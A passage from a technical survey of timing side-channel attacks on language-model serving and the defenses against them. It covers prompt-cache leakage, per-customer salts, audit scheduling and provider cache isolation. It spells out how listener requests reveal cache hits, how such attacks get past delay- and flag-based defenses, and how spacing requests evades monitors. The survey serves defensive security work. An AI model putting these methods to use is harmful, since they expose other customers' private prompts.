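The cost rule for thresholds also applies here. Suppose a missed attack costs $1,000. If wrongly delaying an answer costs one cent, a delay is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 0.001%. If wrongly suspending a customer costs $500, a suspension is worthwhile only when that chance is above 33%. An operator can therefore set different thresholds on the same score, low for delays and much higher for suspensions.

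False alarms often come in bursts, so a reviewer should look for a different kind of evidence before suspending an account, such as whether its requests repeatedly share the same text up to an account number and then differ.

Some responses to an alarm also leak information. Sun and Xiao point out that if a service refuses a request because it would hit the cache, the refusal reveals the hit. Other responses, such as clearing the cache, may not be available. OpenAI, for example, doesn't let customers clear its prompt cache.

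### Graded responses on a processor

In *Fight Hardware with Hardware* (2022), Carnà, Ferracci and colleagues modified Linux to detect cache attacks and respond mildly, because they expected some false alarms. Their detector compares each process's cache misses at different levels. Flushing or refilling a cache usually removes data from every level, so an attacker's accesses tend to miss at all of them. Each suspicious reading adds a point to the process's score, and each normal one subtracts a point. When the score reaches a set limit, the system marks the process and any new process it starts as suspects.

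The system can empty the last-level cache each time before a suspect process runs, or move the process to a core that doesn't share the relevant cache with the victim. It can also switch on the operating system's patches against Meltdown, Spectre and similar attacks for that process alone. It never kills the process, so a false alarm slows the process but doesn't interrupt its work.

Emptying the cache before the suspect runs doesn't help much if the victim is running on another core at the same time and refilling it. To move the suspect, the operator has to know who the victim is, and the detector doesn't identify the victim. Moving the suspect is easier when protecting a local model's text, because the attacker has to share a core with the program that converts tokens to text, and the operator knows which program that is.

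The modified system ran less than 4% slower than one without any protection, and turning on monitoring added negligible overhead. The usual patch against Meltdown can slow some workloads by up to 30%. In a test with attacks running beside harmless programs, patching only the suspected processes reduced the overhead by up to 95% compared with patching every process. That figure is a best case, because Carnà and colleagues chose programs that caused no false alarms or missed attacks. Overhead was higher when the system also emptied caches and moved the suspected processes.

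False alarms were common in the accuracy test when one suspicious reading was enough to trigger an alarm. On one processor, the detector flagged more than half of the harmless programs, including machine-learning programs. The errors fell quickly as the limit was raised, and the detector missed none of the 100 test attacks. But a higher limit gives an attacker more time. With a limit of 100 points, the detector stopped the theft of a 256-byte secret early only if the victim was reading the secret in quick succession.

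None of the victims was an AI system. If the detector wrongly flagged a language-model server, emptying the cache would probably do little harm, since the model's weights don't fit in it, but killing the server would cut off all its users.

### Secret cache keys

Even a well-chosen response comes too late to stop an attacker who needs only one piece of information. Isolation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on detecting suspicious behavior. A server can keep a separate prompt cache for each customer, or add a secret value, called a salt, to each customer's cache keys.

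vLLM's *prefix caching* documentation describes an optional salt that goes into the key of a prompt's first block. Each later key depends on the one before it, so the salt affects them all. Two customers with different salts never reuse each other's entries, even if their prompts are identical.

KVGov, which Addagada proposed in August 2026, calculates the salt from the customer's identity:

salt = HMAC(server's secret, customer ID)

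first key = H(salt, first 16 tokens)

next key = H(previous key, next 16 tokens)

H is a hash function. HMAC is a standard way to combine a hash with a secret, so nobody without the secret can work out another customer's salt. The extra calculation takes 1.3 microseconds.

In 1,000 simulated trials, KVGov reduced the success of PromptPeek, EarlyBird and InputSnatch from 100% to 0%. Addagada acknowledges that both figures follow from how the simulation works. The evidence for the salt is instead that the keys can't match. The simulation is more useful for comparing weaker defenses. Emptying the cache after each session still let PromptPeek succeed in 19.5% of trials and InputSnatch in 9.8%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds nearly stopped PromptPeek but had no effect on InputSnatch, which the simulation allowed to check the cache directly.

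Salts don't protect semantic caches, where the operator has to keep a separate search index for each customer.

### Choosing whom to audit

KVGov also includes ORIGAMI, a scheduler that decides which customers to audit when there isn't time to audit everyone. Let vᵢ be the value of a successful attack on customer i, and pᵢ the probability that the operator audits that customer. The attacker chooses the customer with the highest expected gain, vᵢ(1 − pᵢ). To make that gain as small as possible, ORIGAMI sets

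pᵢ = max(0, 1 − λ / vᵢ)

and chooses λ so that the probabilities add up to the number of audits available.

Suppose the operator can audit one of four customers, whose values are 8, 4, 2 and 1. ORIGAMI audits the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, and never audits the others. The attacker can then expect to gain at most 2.7, compared with 6 if the operator audits each customer with equal probability.

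In a simulation with ten customers and five audits, ORIGAMI reduced the attacker's expected gain by 12.6% compared with random audits when the customers' values were very unequal, but made no difference when the values were equal. In a larger simulation, ORIGAMI reduced breaches by 58% to 67%, but the simulated attacker preferred customers who were more likely to be audited, which a sensible attacker wouldn't do. ORIGAMI also assumes that every audit stops the attack, and it doesn't help the auditor recognize an attack.

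### Where providers separate caches now

OpenAI separates caches by organization and by the region that processes the request. Within an organization, an application can give each customer a separate cache key. OpenAI says in one part of its guide that these keys separate cache reuse, but elsewhere it says they are for separate "cache accounting". It makes no promise about response times, so before relying on the keys to isolate customers, an operator should test whether a prompt cached under one key still gets a faster response under another.

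Anthropic separates caches by organization on every platform. On the Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry, it also separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organization. Anthropic set the workspace separation to start on February 5, 2026. For Amazon Bedrock and the Claude service that Google manages on Google Cloud, Anthropic lists only separation by organization, although Google's documentation describes Claude caches as separate for each Google Cloud project.

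Salts are optional in vLLM, so the operator has to make sure each request carries the right one. The application should set the salt itself and ignore any that a customer supplies.

An application that can't change the server can start each customer's prompts with a random value unique to that customer. This prevents cache matches between customers, but it also prevents shared instructions from being reused across customers.

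### What isolation costs

Separate caches add more delay when each customer sends fewer requests before the cache entry expires. Suppose 1,000 customers use the same 2,119-token instructions, with Addagada's TTFTs of 149.6 milliseconds for a miss and 32.8 for a hit. Only the first request misses in a shared cache, whereas each customer's first request misses when caches are separate. If each customer sends 20 requests before the entry expires, separate caches make 5% of requests miss and raise the average TTFT from about 33 to 39 milliseconds. If each sends only one, every request misses and the average is 149.6. Separate caches also need memory for 1,000 copies of the entry.

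Starting the salt after the shared instructions avoids much of this delay, because only the text after them needs to be kept private. For 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones, Addagada estimates a TTFT of 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps 93% of the time saved by full sharing. With 1,500 shared tokens and 619 private ones, the estimate falls to 63%. These estimates are calculated from the earlier measurements, and current servers don't offer the setting. The operator also has to start the salt before any private text, and an attacker can still learn whether someone has used the shared part.

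Addagada also estimates how common attackers would have to be before private caches become the better choice:

lost benefit / (avoided harm + lost benefit) = 0.30 / (0.65 + 0.30) = 31.6%

The threshold depends heavily on the assumed inputs. If an attack did 100 times as much harm, the threshold would fall to about 0.5%. Sharing may therefore still be unsafe for a hospital even if far fewer than a third of its users are attackers.

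Isolation also works only between customers the server can tell apart. It doesn't protect customers from each other when a relay merges them into one account, as in KeyPooling, and it doesn't stop a thief with a stolen password. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another.

### Hidden hits speed up other requests

Defenses that share a cache but hide the hits are meant to avoid these drawbacks. In *Where the Savings Go* (November 2026), Sun and Xiao argue that the protection is limited. A hit saves work on the GPU, so the requests waiting behind it finish earlier. An attacker can therefore time those requests, even if the server perfectly disguises the timing of the probe.

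Language-model servers work in steps, each of which can process up to a fixed number of tokens. On the L40S GPU in the main experiments, vLLM's default limit was 2,048 tokens. By default, servers take requests in order of arrival and start each step as soon as the previous one ends.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a 1,024-token text is in the cache. The attacker first sends 4,096 new tokens to fill two steps, then sends a probe containing the text and 24 new tokens. Two "listener" requests follow, A with 2,024 new tokens and B with 2,048.

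| Step | If the text is in the cache | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The opening 4,096 tokens | The opening 4,096 tokens |
| 3 | 24 tokens of the probe, all of A | 1,048 tokens of the probe, the first 1,000 tokens of A |
| 4 | All of B | The rest of A, the first 1,024 tokens of B |
| 5 | Nothing | The rest of B |

A hit lets A finish in step 3 instead of step 4. In tests of this method on an idle server, A's answer came about 153 milliseconds after the opening request's answer on a hit, and 304 to 309 milliseconds after it on a miss.

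Sun and Xiao measure success by the attacker's advantage, which is the share of cached texts identified as cached minus the share of uncached texts identified as cached. A perfect attacker scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. The method above scored 0.985 to 0.989 with one probe, even for a 16-token text. The probe's own timing gave an advantage of only 0.07 at that length.

On a busy server, other requests also take up room in each step, so the attacker sends one group of listeners before the probe and another after it, then compares how many finish in each step. Sun and Xiao tested this while replaying real conversation traffic on a vLLM server with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After they corrected a design fault in the first run, the advantage was at least 0.98 at up to half the server's capacity, for texts of 256 to 4,096 tokens. At three-quarters of capacity, it fell as low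 as 0.66, partly because the server had already deleted some of the victims' texts.

In a more realistic test, a victim asked questions about 48 Wikipedia articles, and the application retrieved relevant passages to include in the prompt. The attacker knew when the victim asked each question and had to identify which of four candidates was the first retrieved passage. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance.

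Sun and Xiao didn't test a commercial service, where an attacker may not know the size of each step or which server handles a request. When four servers took requests in turn, a single probe had an advantage of only 0.02 to 0.11, but honest customers also got fewer cache hits. The attack confirms that someone has used a text the attacker already knows, but it doesn't reconstruct unknown text.

### Defenses the attack gets past

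| Defense | What the attacker can still detect | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Making the hit request look like a miss | Time saved for the requests behind it | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Random delays with a standard deviation of 20 ms | The same | 0.67 for one 256-token test, about 0.99 for 1,024 tokens or more |
| Releasing answers only at set times | A listener that moves into an earlier time slot | Not measured |
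| CacheSolidarity | The first hit by another user, and later the effect of the flags | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| SafeKV | Any text it has made shareable | Not measured |
| A separate salt for each account | Nothing about other accounts' text | 0 by design |

Random delays would have to be very long to work. Reducing the attacker's advantage to 0.1 took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer, 9 to 16 times the shift the attacker was trying to detect. Sun and Xiao didn't test Mirage, but their argument should apply to it too.

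Another problem with CacheSolidarity is that the position of a flag depends partly on the victim's prompt. An attacker can measure how much of a later prompt the server reuses, use that to locate the flag, and infer what the victim sent.

A monitor might detect the attack from its requests. At half capacity, testing a 1,024-token text took 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds, each asking for one token of output. That pattern should be easy to spot on a service for ordinary conversations, but it resembles a batch job that sorts long documents into categories. A monitor that ignores the text can't distinguish a good imitation of such a job from a real one. Spacing the requests about 5 milliseconds apart reduced the attacker's advantage to between 0.56 and 0.66 on a busy server. On an idle server with a different GPU, gaps of up to 30 milliseconds didn't help.

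Sun and Xiao also prove a general limit. If a customer benefits from a shared text, the customer's requests must behave differently because of it, and that difference is information. For a given text,

average benefit ≤ R × k × e

where R is the largest possible benefit, k is the number of other accounts that use the text, and e is the advantage the operator allows an attacker. If the most time a customer could save is one second, one other account uses the text and e is 0.01, sharing can save the customer at most 10 milliseconds on average. If 100 other accounts use it, the limit is a full second and no longer restricts anything. The result therefore leaves room to share popular public instructions, but almost none to share one person's private text safely.

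If shared cache hits must leak nothing, only the provider can benefit from them. It could skip the repeated work but hold each answer until a server without shared hits would have released it. The GPU would use less energy, but customers would get no faster service and might wait slightly longer.

### Choosing between isolation and detection

Isolating prompt caches should come before detection wherever the server can identify customers. Detection is more useful on shared hardware, where isolation can mean paying for a whole machine. Even there, the lack of detector tests with language models as victims is a good reason to isolate the most sensitive work.

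In the last column, "replace" means relying on detection instead of isolation, "back up" means using both, and "drop" means the operator doesn't need detection or can't make it work.

| Shared resource | Isolation available | Cost of isolation | Role of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache on the operator's own server | A salt for each customer | Each customer's first request repeats work on shared text | Back up, to catch stolen accounts and missing salts |
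| Prompt cache with long public instructions | A salt that starts after the instructions | An estimated 7% of the time saved in the best example, plus changes to the server | Back up |
| Prompt cache at OpenAI or Anthropic, between organizations | Already in place | No extra cost to the operator | Drop |
| The same cache, between one application's customers | Workspaces, cache keys (after a timing test) or a random value at the start of each prompt | Less sharing, and a limited number of workspaces | Back up, by counting guesses in the application |
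| Prompt cache behind a relay that merges customers | None until the relay passes on identifiers | Changes to the relay and the provider's service | Replace for now, with mild responses |
| Semantic cache | A separate index for each customer | No reuse of answers between customers | Back up |
| Processor core | A core reserved for the victim, or hyperthreading switched off | Unused capacity or a slower machine | Replace if the cost is too high, with graded responses |
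| Last-level processor cache | A separate machine | The price of the machine | Replace only for less sensitive work |
| GPU | One customer per GPU | Unused GPU time | Replace only for less sensitive work |
| Hardware run by an untrusted host | The customer's own hardware | The full price of the hardware | Replace if the customer must use the host, together with AEX-Notify or the TDX check |
| Space around a device that gives off signals | A locked or guarded room | Building and staff costs | Drop, because timing and memory records contain no trace |
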